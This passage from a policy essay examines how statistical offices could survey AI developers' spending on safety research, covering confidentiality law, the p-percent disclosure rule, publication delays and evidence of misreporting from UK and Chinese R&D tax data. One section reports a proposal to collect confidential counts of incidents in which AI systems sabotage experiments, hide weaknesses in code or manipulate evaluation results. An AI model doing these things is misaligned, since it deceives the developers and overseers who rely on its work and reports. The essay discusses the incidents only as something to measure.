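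The reference items are voluntary and exist partly to let countries test questions before the OECD revises the manual or adds an annex. One or two statistical offices could ask AI developers a trial question about safety research, publish what went wrong and offer a better version to other offices.

The OECD also holds that the quality of research statistics depends on repeated contact with respondents. Companies don't keep their accounts in Frascati categories, so someone has to translate the figures, and the person who learned to do it last year may have left. A statistician who talks to the company regularly can explain the categories again and find out when its practice has changed. The two agencies behind the merged US survey planned up to 140 interviews to test how former BERD respondents understood the new form. In a survey of a handful of AI developers, a statistician could interview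 every one before settling on a safety question.

### A full count of a few developers

Frontier AI research takes place at so few companies that a survey could include all of them, which would remove sampling error and the need for sampling weights. Each missing answer would matter more, though, because statisticians could not estimate OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's answers from those of a similar company.

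Statistical offices already treat their largest respondents individually. In the United States, account managers look after the companies that perform the most research. Different passages of the operations plan put the number of these companies at anywhere from 100 to about 500. The two agencies call the programme very successful at encouraging these companies to respond. Several European offices have similar units, which try to reconcile everything a large company reports in different surveys.

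An account manager for AI developers could notice if a company moved a large team from "capability" to "safety" between two returns and ask why. But the manager would need to understand the research well enough to question the answer, and people who can do that are expensive to hire and in demand at those same companies. A good relationship also does not settle what the company should count, and it might even make the office reluctant to challenge an important respondent.

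It is hard to decide which companies belong in the full count. A threshold for research spending would include companies that build on other developers' models, but a threshold for training compute would exclude a company that does safety research on existing models. Nonprofits that test AI models would fall into a separate part of the US survey, which covers organisations with a payroll of at least $500,000. A national total for AI safety research would need both parts.

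### Research spread across borders

The part of a multinational developer that one national survey covers can have a very different safety share from the whole company.

Take an American developer with a laboratory in London:

| Location | All research, in millions of dollars | Safety research, in millions of dollars | Safety share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,500 | 180 | 4% |
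| United Kingdom | 500 | 70 | 14% |
| Worldwide | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |

The British figures would make the company look very committed to safety, but they would cover only a tenth of its research. They may be even less complete if the London researchers run their experiments on the parent's chips in Iowa. Depending on how the company charges for computing internally, the British return may include the researchers' salaries but leave out most of their computing costs.

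The US survey also covers American companies' research abroad, so it could collect an American parent's worldwide safety share. A foreign company's American subsidiary, however, reports only its own operations and those it owns, and treats its parent as an unrelated company. A Chinese developer's California subsidiary with 20 researchers would report on their work but not on the developer's main laboratory.

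Other official data can help check a multinational's answers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025), which compiles the US national accounts, uses the research survey to evaluate its own surveys of American multinationals and foreign companies' American affiliates. The bureau's surveys have no safety category, so they could confirm a company's total research but not how much of it is for safety.

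The remaining option is for each parent company to report worldwide figures to its home country, using one definition that several countries have agreed on. This would work reasonably well for American developers. Chinese developers would report to the Chinese government. Confidentiality laws usually prevent statistical offices from sharing companies' answers, so other governments would have to decide how far to trust a figure they couldn't check against those answers.

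### Companies that appear or change quickly

NCSES built its list of companies for the 2023 survey from the 2022 register. A developer founded in January 2023 could have hired 200 researchers by the summer and still have been missing from that year's survey. If the next survey included it, its first figures would have appeared in October 2026, almost four years after it was founded.

Established companies can also drop off the list. While updating its contacts for 2023, the bureau found that 100 large research performers from the previous year's sample were missing from the new list, mostly because of mergers, acquisitions and other changes in structure. It added them by hand. AI companies restructure, buy each other and hire away whole teams often enough for this to be a regular problem.

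To catch such cases, the bureau supplements the register with company filings and membership lists from industry associations in fields such as aerospace and pharmaceuticals. The membership list of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, could serve the same purpose. According to the Federal Register (2025), the bureau also mails a business classification report every quarter to help it place new companies in the right industry. But a new developer that avoids publicity and joins no association would be difficult to find until its payroll grew or a cloud provider agreed to identify large customers.

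### Ways to publish sooner

A delay of 21 or 22 months matters little for a figure that changes slowly, such as a country's research spending as a share of GDP, but it is very long for AI. By the time official statistics on 2024 came out in October 2026, several generations of AI models had been released and replaced.

One remedy is to ask companies what they expect to spend next year. The 2023 survey did this, and NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* includes an estimate of $993 billion for all US research in 2024, published months before the business survey for that year. Forecasts work fairly well when the errors of thousands of companies offset each other. An AI developer's plans for safety research are less reliable, because a delayed product or a chip shortage can lead managers to reassign the computing power set aside for it.

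Published company accounts are another early source. In November 2026, *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (Gibson, 2026) reported OECD data showing that research spending by the largest corporate investors had risen in 2025 and accelerated sharply. That is a year ahead of the US survey. However, the Census Bureau notes that privately held companies don't report research spending to the US securities regulator, and published accounts rarely divide research by purpose. Accounts could therefore give an early figure for some developers' total research spending, but not for the part spent on safety.

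Shorter reporting cycles seem more promising, at least for computing power. The Census Bureau already publishes results every two weeks from a survey of business conditions, with questions that companies can answer quickly, such as those about revenue and staff. A developer that labels its computing jobs as they run could report chip-hours almost as easily. Full spending figures would take longer, because accountants have to close the books and divide up shared costs.

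Quarterly figures would fluctuate, though. Suppose a developer uses 5 million chip-hours for safety research every quarter. Its research as a whole uses 50 million chip-hours in each of the first three quarters and 200 million in the fourth, which includes a large training run. Safety's share of computing power would be 10 percent in each of the first three quarters, 2.5 percent in the fourth, and 5.7 percent for the year. A figure for a single week, like the one Anthropic measured, could be even more misleading if the week fell before or during such a run. An office that published every quarter would do well to give the total for the past four quarters beside each new figure, and to collect figures on money and staff once a year.

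## What confidentiality rules allow to be published about a few developers

An office that collected safety figures from five AI developers every quarter might be able to publish very little, because in such a small group even a total can reveal what one company reported.

### Why companies can answer frankly

Official surveys depend on companies reporting figures that they would not show a competitor. In return, the government promises not to identify the companies or use their answers against them.

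Section 9 of Title 13 of the U.S. Code lets Census Bureau officials use a company's answers only for statistics. They may not publish anything that would identify the company's data, and only sworn staff may see its return. The company's own copy of the return is also immune from legal process. If investors sued a developer for exaggerating its safety research, they could not force it to produce its survey return, but the section does not protect the payroll and computing records behind the return.

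The federal statistical confidentiality act, in *Title 44* of the U.S. Code, covers any agency that collects data for exclusively statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality. It defines nonstatistical purposes to include administrative, regulatory, law enforcement and court uses that affect an identifiable respondent (U.S. Code, 2018). A regulator therefore could not use a developer's answers to show that the developer had missed a safety target, and the tax authority could not use them to challenge the developer's research tax credit.

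Under Title 44, officials who wilfully disclose protected answers can be imprisoned for up to five years, fined up to $250,000, or both. Title 13 has the same maximum prison term and a $5,000 fine, though the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) notes that a later general law may allow a higher fine.

Companies that lie get less protection, because an exception in the U.S. Code lets an agency pass on their answers so that false statements can be prosecuted.

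European law has similar protections. The EU's 2009 regulation on European statistics restricts confidential data to statistical purposes unless the company clearly consents to another use, and leaves penalties largely to member states. In the UK, the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 protects information that identifies a company or a person, and unlawful disclosure is punishable by up to two years in prison. The British act has broader exceptions, including court orders and criminal investigations, so a British developer would have somewhat less assurance of confidentiality than an American one.

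When Congress passed the US act, it found that declining trust in confidentiality makes statistics less accurate and complete. The act cites no evidence for this, but a developer that expects a regulator to read its answers has a reason to classify every doubtful project as safety research. That reason mostly disappears if nobody outside the statistical office will see those answers.

The government can still collect data for regulation, but Title 44 requires a statistical agency to clearly distinguish such data from statistical data and to warn the public, before collecting it, that it may be used this way. The government could not run a confidential survey for three years and then decide to use the answers to enforce a target.

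The act also lets an agency appoint outsiders as its agents, under the same duties and penalties as its own staff. A statistical office could use this to bring in AI researchers who understand a developer's projects well enough to question how the developer classified them. It would have to choose them carefully, since many of the best-qualified people have worked for one of the developers or may want to.

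### How an office decides what to hide

A table can reveal a company's spending even if it leaves out company names. If a country has only one frontier developer, the national total for frontier safety research is that company's spending. If it has two, each can subtract its own spending from the total to learn the other's.

For this reason, statistical offices usually require at least three companies to contribute to any total they publish. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of guidance for European statistical offices, describes this minimum and two other tests for when one or two companies account for most of a total.

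Under the dominance rule, a statistical agency withholds a total if the largest contributors make up more than a set percentage of it. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service has used a simple version, in which it withholds a figure if one company accounts for 60 percent or more of it, unless that company gives written permission.

A confidentiality rule based only on the largest company's share can allow publication of a total that lets one company closely estimate another's figure. Suppose a total of 100,000 includes one company with 50,000 and another with 49,000. The largest has half the total, so a 90 percent dominance rule would allow publication. But the company with 49,000 can subtract its own figure and conclude that its rival has at most 51,000, which is 2 percent above the true figure.

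The p-percent rule is designed to prevent this. The office removes the two largest contributions from the total and hides the total if what remains is less than p percent of the largest:

**Hide the total if: total − largest − second largest < p percent of the largest**

The remainder is the error in the second-largest company's best estimate of the largest company's figure. No other single company can get a proportionally closer estimate of another's figure by subtracting its own from the total, so if the total is safe from the second-largest company, it is safe from the others too.

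*Magnitude tabular data* recommends this rule over a dominance rule for the top two companies, which tends to hide more than necessary. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices* is a review based partly on agencies' replies from 2004. It found that the Census Bureau used the p-percent rule for its economic census and kept the value of p secret.

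### Two groups of five developers

The table shows what five invented developers spend on safety research, in millions of dollars. In both cases they spend $1 billion in total, and p is 15.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 500 | 700 |
| Developer B | 300 | 240 |
| Developer C | 120 | 30 |
| Developer D | 50 | 20 |
| Developer E | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Remainder without A and B | 200 | 60 |
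| 15 percent of A's figure | 75 | 105 |
| Can the total appear? | Yes | No |

In case 1, B can subtract its $300 million from the total and conclude that A spends at most $700 million. This is 40 percent above A's true figure, so the office can publish the total. In case 2, the same subtraction gives $760 million, which is within 9 percent of A's true figure, so the office has to hide the total.

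Case 2 may well be closer to the real industry. If one or two developers have much larger research budgets than the rest, an official survey could get complete and honest answers from all five and still not be allowed to publish a total.

The value of p is kept secret because a rival could use it to improve its guess. If B knew that p was 15, it could infer from the publication of the total in case 1 that C, D and E together spend at least 15 percent as much as A. Since A and these three spend $700 million in total, A could spend no more than about $609 million. B's estimate would then be 22 percent too high, compared with 40 percent without knowing p.

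The total in Case 1 is also less safe to publish than it looks if the developers know a lot about each other. The basic rule assumes that B knows little about the smaller companies, but AI developers hire one another's staff and can estimate rivals' headcounts from public profiles. If B could estimate the combined spending of C, D and E to within 30 percent, or $60 million, it could estimate A's spending to within 12 percent. A stricter version of the rule accounts for such knowledge and, with p still at 15, would prevent publication of the total.

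Mergers can have the same effect. A statistical office has to combine the figures of companies under one owner before it applies the rule. If A bought C in case 1, the largest contribution would be $620 million and the remainder would fall to $80 million, below the new limit of $93 million. The office would then remove the total from its tables, even though no company had changed its spending.

### Hiding a second figure to protect the first

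Splitting the total into the three lines suggested earlier for a safety survey (loss of control, misuse, and reliability or bias) creates a new problem. Here is a possible split for case 1, in millions of dollars:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | Reliability or bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 200 | 250 | 50 | 500 |
| Developer B | 150 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
| Developer C | 60 | 10 | 50 | 120 |
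| Developer D | 20 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Developer E | 10 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| All five | 440 | 320 | 240 | 1,000 |

The misuse figure fails the test because removing the two largest contributions leaves only $20 million, less than the $37.5 million minimum. The other two lines pass.

Hiding only the misuse figure would not protect it, because anyone could subtract the other two lines, $440 million and $240 million, from the $1,000 million total and get $320 million. The office therefore has to hide a second figure, even though that figure would be safe to publish by itself. If it hid the $240 million for reliability or bias, readers would see the total and the $440 million for loss of control, and would know only that the two hidden lines add up to $560 million.

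The official figures for AI research have gaps of this kind. In its 2022 table, NCSES puts AI research by makers of medical equipment at $572 million. It withholds the figure for the rest of "miscellaneous" manufacturing. It also withholds the category total, because readers could subtract the $572 million from it to work out the missing figure.

Readers can often narrow down withheld figures by subtraction. For chemicals, the same table gives a total of $292 million for AI research but withholds the figures for three of the six branches. The three published branches add up to $245 million, so the withheld ones must total about $47 million. A statistical office has to check that the range of possible values for each withheld figure is wide enough to protect each company. It uses software to check large tables.

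### Breakdowns by country and by year

If developers A, B and D in case 1 did all their research in one country, and C and E did theirs in another, neither country's statistical office could publish its total. In the first country, A and B would account for all but $50 million of the $850 million spent. The second country would have only two companies.

The combined total of $1 billion would still be safe to publish. But statistical offices usually cannot share companies' answers, so none of the three figures would appear unless the countries agreed on a way to pool the data.

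Readers can also subtract figures published at different times. If an office released a first total of $970 million before E had answered, and then a revised total of $1 billion, anyone who knew that E was late could work out that it spent $30 million. The rolling four-quarter totals that would smooth out large training runs carry a similar risk. The change from one total to the next equals the newest quarter minus the same quarter a year earlier, so if the office had published the earlier quarter, readers could work out the newest one even if the office withheld it.

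The office may also have to stop publishing a total partway through a series. If spending shifted from case 1 to case 2 over two years, the office would have to withhold the total just as one company came to dominate safety research, when many readers would most want it.

These problems grow with the number of tables. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2023) notes that the share of hidden figures tends to rise as an agency produces more detailed statistics from the same answers. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) adds that people can sometimes use additional statistics to reverse engineer figures an agency has already hidden. An office surveying five developers would therefore do better to choose a few figures at the start and publish the same ones every time, rather than add breakdowns on request.

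### Getting the companies' consent

The simplest way to publish a withheld total is to ask for consent from the companies whose data it would reveal. Title 44 allows disclosure in identifiable form if the company gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves and no other law forbids it.

In case 2, the office would need consent only from A. If A agreed to the publication of the total, the next company to protect would be B, with $240 million. Subtracting A and B from the total leaves $60 million, which is more than 15 percent of B's figure ($36 million), so the office could publish the total. If A refused, consent from B, C, D and E would not help.

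A might agree, because a total that shows it spending heavily on safety would be good publicity. But A should not also announce its own $700 million without telling the statistical office, because C could then subtract that figure and its own $30 million from the total and conclude that B spends at most $270 million. That is 12.5 percent above B's actual spending, which is too close when p is 15. If four of the five developers published their own figures, an official total would reveal the fifth company's. The office might therefore have to publish less about the group when some developers disclose their own spending.

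US agencies have differed in how they use consent. According to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, the Bureau of Economic Analysis very rarely obtained it. The Department of Agriculture's statistical service allowed it for its regular estimates if every company at risk of disclosure agreed, and renewed the agreements every five years. Companies could withdraw, and the service did not accept consent for its farm census. An AI survey that depended on consent could be unable to publish its main figure in any year when the largest developer withdrew.

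EU trade statistics protect only the companies that ask for confidentiality, instead of protecting companies by default. *Magnitude tabular data* explains that the usual rules would have hidden a very large part of the detailed trade tables, and that for a long time there were no serious complaints about the exception. A similar exception would probably achieve little for statistics on AI safety research, because frontier developers have lawyers who would ask for confidentiality, while thousands of exporters may never think to.

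### Ranges, averages and larger groups

An office that cannot publish an exact total might publish a range. In case 2, the $60 million remainder is $45 million short of the $105 million limit, so the top of the range would have to be at least $45 million above the true total. A range of $900 million to $1.1 billion would be wide enough. B could then conclude only that A spends at most $860 million, which is 23 percent above A's actual spending. For most readers, a safety total of roughly $1 billion would be nearly as useful as an exact one.

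A statistical office could also publish counts of companies. The Census Bureau does not regard the number of establishments behind a figure as a disclosure, so it may publish that number even where it withholds the dollar amount. An office could similarly report that two developers spend less than 5 percent of their research money on safety, two spend between 5 and 10 percent, and one spends more than 10 percent. This works only if the companies are spread across these ranges. If all five were below 5 percent, the count would reveal the range for each of them.

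Averaging the companies' percentages could also help, since the percentages are likely to vary less than the budgets. Suppose the safety shares of the developers in case 2 are 7, 4, 3, 10 and 5 percent, which gives a simple average of 5.8 percent. B can subtract its own 4 points from the sum of 29, but the other 25 could be divided among its four rivals in many ways, so B learns very little about A. The average gives small and large developers equal weight, so it indicates what share a typical developer devotes to safety but can't be used to measure the industry's total effort.

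Publishing an overall safety share weighted by spending requires more caution. Readers who know the companies' combined research spending from published accounts can multiply it by the share to recover the total safety spending that the office meant to keep confidential.

The office could also add more companies. If ten smaller organisations that each spend $5 million on safety joined the group in case 2, the remainder would rise from $60 million to $110 million, just above the limit of $105 million. The office could then publish a total of $1.05 billion. This total would no longer cover only frontier developers, but that seems a small drawback compared with having no figure.

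### Added noise

Statistical offices can also alter the data slightly before they add it up. In one common method, they multiply each company's answer by a random factor, such as 0.9 or 1.1. The changes mostly cancel out across thousands of companies of similar size, but when one company dominates a total, its change remains and hides its true answer.

Suppose that in case 2 the computer raises the answers of A, C and E by 10 percent and lowers those of B and D by 10 percent. The published total would be $1.048 billion, less than 5 percent too high. B would subtract its own $240 million and estimate A's spending at $808 million, about 15 percent too high. With other random factors B's estimate might be much closer, but B would have no way to know that.

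In April 2026, Bockrath and Yorgason reported in *Noise Infusion at BEA* that the Bureau of Economic Analysis had begun to switch from hiding figures to adding noise to them. Soon afterward, the US Department of Commerce ordered the bureau and the Census Bureau to stop using noise in any of the statistics they publish, as Ted describes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. NCSES belongs to a different agency, but the Census Bureau tabulates the NCSES business survey, so the ban probably rules out this method for an American survey of AI developers.

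The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns that statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. Bureau officials also said at an event that the changes were hard to explain to data users, according to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026). In *a new threat to economic data*, Goldschlag considers noise necessary for publishing detailed figures without exposing the people and businesses behind them.

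Goldschlag's argument is strong for detailed tables, where the choice is often between a slightly wrong figure and none, but weaker for a survey of five developers. If noise can move a company's answer by 10 percent, the industry's safety share could seem to rise from 5.5 to 6 percent when nothing had changed. Publishing a range gives companies similar protection and makes the uncertainty obvious to readers.

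### Supervised access for researchers

Approved researchers can study companies' individual answers, or microdata, without the office publishing them. The US BERD Survey's microdata is available at secure research centres that the Census Bureau runs with universities and other institutions. The bureau judges each proposal by its benefit to the bureau's work, scientific merit, feasibility and risk of disclosure. Applicants also need a background check and fingerprinting, and take on the same lifelong duty of secrecy as bureau staff. Approval is expected to take 12 to 24 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service.

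A researcher with access to five developers' survey returns could check whether two companies had classified similar projects differently, or recalculate every safety share under each of the rules for mixed work. The results could improve the next questionnaire considerably.

Publishing the findings would be harder, because the office reviews all results before they leave the centre. In a study of 5,000 companies, a researcher can report an average relationship without revealing anything about any one company. With five companies, even the statement that "every developer's safety share fell" discloses something about each one. Researchers could therefore learn the answer to the public's main question but be unable to publish it.

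### Confidential reporting on AI research

The confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues recommend to governments is a version of the statistical bargain. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, they suggest that this reporting could produce industry-wide aggregates. They consider four measures promising for this: the distribution of computing power, the capital share of research spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research.

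High-stakes decisions include whether to launch a training run, how to divide computing power between teams and whether to release a model. After each decision, staff would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. Subversion incidents include AI systems sabotaging experiments, hiding weaknesses in code and manipulating evaluation results. Chan and colleagues rate the decision data as highly sensitive and the incident data as moderately to highly sensitive, because the incident data could damage confidence in a company's products and reveal its vulnerabilities.

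None of the four is a share for safety research, but the same system could include one. A government that already collected confidential data on how computing power is distributed could add safety research as a category.

Chan and colleagues note that companies might understate how much research they have automated for fear of government intervention. Confidentiality would also help with this problem, because a legal bar on regulatory use would remove much of that fear. It would also rule out some of the uses they propose. They suggest that companies could share sensitive measures with key government decision makers, but under statistical law those officials could not receive a named company's answers in order to act on them.

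The four measures are not equally suitable for industry totals. Developers could answer the questions about decisions by choosing from a list, and an office could report how many gave each answer. For the capital share, the office would have to add up computing costs and total spending separately and ensure that neither could be worked out from the published percentage.

Incidents are the hardest data to aggregate. Suppose one developer reports 12 attempts at subversion, another reports one and the other three report none. The p-percent rule would hide the total, because nothing remains after subtracting the two largest contributions. Even if the office could publish the total of 13, readers would not know whether the incidents were trivial or alarming. The developer that reported 12 might even have the best monitoring and so be the safest of the five. Reporting a serious incident only to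 a statistical office also seems wrong, because its officials could not tell a regulator about it.

### Industry totals and named companies

An industry total for safety research could show whether it was growing as fast as capability research, and whether the amounts were so small that governments should fund more of it themselves. A total also gives developers little reason to exaggerate, because no reader will credit an individual developer for a high figure.

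Readers cannot use a total to hold any one developer to account. Suppose that in case 1, A cuts its safety spending from $500 million to $350 million while B raises its own from $300 million to $450 million. The total is still $1 billion, so it does not show A's cut. If E stopped all its safety research, the total would fall by only 3 percent. Nobody could use such a figure to check OpenAI's 2023 pledge or to decide which developer to work for, invest in or regulate.

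An industry total does put some pressure on companies from within, because each developer knows its own safety share and could compare it with the industry's. If a company devotes 3 percent to safety and the industry as a whole devotes 6 percent, the company's safety researchers could point this out to their managers. But this works only if managers care about the comparison, and the least cautious developer is the most likely to ignore it.

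Publishing figures for named developers would make the developers more accountable but the figures less accurate. The developer with a $1 billion mixed training run could report a safety share of 4, 9 or 14 percent, depending on the rule it used. It has little to gain from choosing 14 in a confidential survey, but it has a strong incentive to do so if its figure will appear beside those of its rivals. Named figures would therefore need a stricter definition and an outside auditor.

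The objection is right about accountability, but it doesn't justify publishing official survey answers. Developers who expected publication would write the whole return with publicity in mind, which would make the industry total less reliable too. Governments that want both accountability and reliable totals should use a confidential survey for the totals and a separate, explicitly regulatory disclosure for the few figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power.

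## How accurate companies' answers are

Companies have less reason to exaggerate when their answers are confidential, but they can still misread a question, guess the answer or never receive the form. The best evidence of how large these errors are comes from countries that record the same research twice, usually in a survey and in tax claims.

### The £16 billion that a British survey missed

Companies in the UK can claim tax relief on R&D, so the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), also records the R&D spending they report. Claims for the tax year 2020 to 2021 covered about £38 billion of R&D. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had estimated £26.9 billion from its survey for 2020, although both offices used the Frascati definition.

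The gap was odd because not every company that does research claims the relief, and in most countries the survey figure is higher. ONS (2022) therefore compared the two sets of records company by company. The amounts matched well for businesses that appeared in both, but the survey's list covered about 40,000 businesses, while about 84,600 companies had claimed relief.

The ONS had built its list from other business surveys, which include every company with at least 250 employees but only a random sample of smaller ones. A small company that those surveys had never sampled could not get onto the list, however much research it did. This gap mattered less in the 1980s, when the method took shape and research was more closely tied to company size.

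Because the ONS could not go back and survey the missing companies, it counted the companies in its general Annual Business Survey that did research, compared that count with the one in the research survey for each company size and product type, and scaled the spending up to match. This added £15.0 billion to the estimate for 2018, £15.6 billion for 2019 and £16.1 billion for 2020. The 2020 total rose to £43.0 billion, 60 percent above the original figure, and the estimates for Scotland and Wales more than doubled.

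Some of the extra £16 billion from the correction may not be research. The Annual Business Survey asks companies whether they do research, not how much. The ONS used tax records to check that the companies in both surveys did similar amounts of research on average, but it still relied on companies to know what counts as research. The OECD has since advised statisticians to treat such yes-or-no answers "with great caution", because companies may say they do R&D when they only do routine programming.

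The first regular release to use the new method, in November 2022, put business research at £46.9 billion for 2021. According to Science|Business' *Controversy intensifies over UK R&D tax relief* (2022), advocates for small businesses used the release to condemn a cut in tax relief the government had just announced. The same month, ONS (2022) followed up with work on redesigning the survey. It planned a better sampling method for the 2022 figures and expected to finish a wider overhaul of its research statistics in 2024.

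The most encouraging finding for AI developers comes from Darren Morgan, an ONS official, who told a House of Commons committee that the match between the two sources for big companies was "pretty good". Matching figures can still both be wrong, because the same finance department may have taken them from the same spreadsheet.

The British error could also recur among smaller organisations. A statistical office would not overlook OpenAI, but it could easily miss a 15-person firm that designs safety tests. If such firms do a larger share of safety research than of AI research in general, missing them would make the estimate of safety's share of national AI research too low.

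### Chinese companies at a tax threshold

The British survey gave companies no reward for reporting high R&D spending, but China's InnoCom programme cuts the corporate income tax of certified high-tech companies to 15 percent. The normal rate was 33 percent for domestic companies until 2008 and 25 percent afterwards. To qualify, a company has to spend a minimum share of its sales on R&D, which since 2008 has been 3 percent for large companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 6 percent for small ones. A company just below its threshold can therefore gain a lot by reporting slightly more R&D.

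*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies clustered at the threshold for their own size and not at the thresholds for the other two sizes. Large foreign-owned companies did not cluster before 2008, when they already paid low taxes, but clustered clearly at 3 percent afterwards. In 2011, the programme raised reported research by about 25 percent among large companies near the threshold, 17 percent among medium-sized ones and 10 percent among small ones.

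To find out how much of this was real, the economists used a feature of Chinese accounting. Companies there record R&D under administrative expenses, alongside items such as office salaries and business travel. If a company relabels its travel costs as research, its reported research spending rises and its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount.

The records fit this pattern. At the threshold for large companies, other administrative expenses dropped by 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The drop was 1.4 percent of sales for small companies and 1.3 percent for medium-sized ones. Chen and colleagues found no such drop when they tested each group at the other groups' thresholds, and no sign that companies had manipulated their sales or other costs.

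A company's office expenses may drop because it relabelled some of them as research, but also because it cut them to pay for research or began to record its research more carefully. The economists therefore built a model of how companies choose between doing more research and relabelling, and fitted it to data on large companies. They estimated that relabelling made up 24.2 percent of the research that participating companies reported. The share was 4.3 percent for a company at the 10th percentile and 42.3 percent for one at the 90th.

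That average is a share of all reported research, so relabelling must have made up a larger share of the increase. A large company that reports research spending of exactly 3 percent of sales, and relabels the average share, really spends about 2.3 percent. In the model, the programme raised the median company's real research by 16.4 percent. At that rate, this company would have spent just under 2 percent without the programme. Its reported research therefore rose by about 1 percentage point, of which relabelling accounts for roughly 0.7. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it suggests that a reward can increase relabelling more than real research.

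In the model, overstating research slightly costs a company little, but the cost rises quickly as the overstatement grows. Companies relabel more when they have poor research opportunities or are offered a larger tax cut. With a 6 percent threshold, for example, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raises the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points.

The 24 percent relabelling figure may not apply to AI developers' safety research, because it comes from a study of Chinese manufacturers and a large tax cut. But relabelling would be easier for a developer in one respect, because it could move a research project from one category to another, while the manufacturers had to pass off office costs as research. If 4 percent of a developer's research is clearly for safety and another 10 percent has mixed aims, the developer could reach a 10 percent target by reclassifying three-fifths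 of the mixed work as safety research.

The economists' method would also be useful in a safety survey. Five developers are too few to show a cluster at a threshold, but a statistician could compare each company's answers over time. If a company's reported safety research rose by 3 percentage points in the year a target took effect, while its general model evaluation fell by 3 points, the company should have to explain why. The survey would need to collect both categories from the start.

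### Errors in British tax claims

The tax claims that exposed the gap in the British survey also contained many errors. HMRC first estimated error and fraud at 3.6 percent of the cost of the relief for 2020 to 2021. According to the International Accounting Bulletin, it later changed its method and raised the estimate to 16.7 percent overall, and to 24.4 percent for the scheme for small and medium-sized companies.

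HMRC assesses the risk of every claim but can examine only some in detail. Examining only suspicious claims wouldn't show how common errors are among the rest, so HMRC began a programme of mandatory enquiries into randomly selected claims. About half of the claims by smaller companies were at least partly non-compliant, according to the accountancy body ICAEW.

| Tax year | Error and fraud, as a share of the cost of relief | Amount |
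|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2021 | 16.7% | £1.13 billion |
| 2021 to 2022 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
| 2022 to 2023 | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023 to 2024 | 6.4% | £493 million |

The two middle rows come from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). The last row comes from the advisory firm Azets, which also reports HMRC's estimate of about 5.3 percent for each of the next two years. HMRC's first estimate for 2021 to 2022 was only 4.9 percent.

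Part of the improvement probably came from better checks. HMRC now requires companies to submit more information, and to submit it digitally, and it has added about 300 compliance staff. But the government also made the relief for small companies less generous over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the checks. Fraud and error in these reliefs still led the National Audit Office, which audits the government's spending, to qualify HMRC's accounts again for 2025 to 2026.

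These rates also depend on the inspectors' judgement. The accounting firm RSM UK, which defends clients in these enquiries, complains that inspectors can ignore the facts of a claim and that some small companies abandon legitimate claims because defending them costs too much. If so, the estimates count some real research as error.

Large claims were more reliable. RSM UK reports that 75 percent of claims above £1 million were fully compliant, compared with 29 to 58 percent of smaller ones. A frontier developer's claim would be far above £1 million, but even in that group a quarter of claims were not fully compliant.

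The British survey had missed thousands of companies before the revision, but errors in the tax claims made the shortfall look larger than it was. Companies in the small-company scheme claimed for £15.7 billion of research in 2020 to 2021. If 24.4 percent of that was wrong, the overstatement was about £3.8 billion, or a third of the original gap between the tax claims and the survey.

### Amazon and the line around research

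The OECD warns that companies seem increasingly unwilling to distinguish R&D from other technology development, and may either ignore the survey or report all their technology development as R&D. It describes this as a possible trend and cannot say how large it is, because statistical confidentiality rules prevent people from examining the answers together.

Amazon's public accounts combine R&D with the cost of running websites and data centres in a single figure for "technology and content". Bloomberg View's *Amazon Doesn't Believe in Research and Development Spending* puts that figure at $22.6 billion for 2017. If all of it counted as R&D, Amazon would have been the world's largest corporate R&D spender by several billion dollars.

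In September 2017, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, asked Amazon to disclose its research costs separately. It repeated the request in November. In a third letter, the SEC (2018) asked whether Amazon could identify or estimate these costs.

Amazon (2018) replied that any dividing line "would be imprecise and inconsistent with our approach to innovation". It said that its employees routinely worked on new products and improvements to existing ones at the same time, and that it did not organise its staff, projects or budgets around the distinction. For example, it had spent more on its voice assistant, Alexa, after launch than on the original design. The SEC closed its review in March 2018 without obtaining a separate figure.

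Amazon's argument is only partly convincing. The OECD points out that the company's accounts mention R&D tax credits, which require some estimate of eligible research, so Amazon could apparently separate research from its other work when it had a financial reason to. The OECD also cautions that the letter may not represent how companies answer confidential surveys.

AI developers could make a similar argument with some justification. The same engineers may study a model, train it and improve the product that uses it, so measuring safety research separately would require dividing up their work. Anthropic was at least able to divide its computing power to produce its 6 percent figure, although it left out the mixed work.

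A developer's safety share of research spending would fall if it reported all its technology work as research, and rise if it relabelled other work as safety research. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on real research, including $300 million, or 6 percent, on safety. If it also reports $3 billion of routine engineering as research, the share falls to 3.75 percent. If it then relabels $180 million of its other reported research as safety research, the share returns to 6 percent. A survey office that checked only whether the percentage looked plausible would miss both errors.

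### Rewards and challenges

A developer has little to gain from inflating a confidential answer that regulators are not allowed to use. If developers respond to rewards as the Chinese manufacturers did, they will relabel more work as safety research when their safety share is published than when it is confidential. A legal target could increase relabelling further, since missing it might delay a product.

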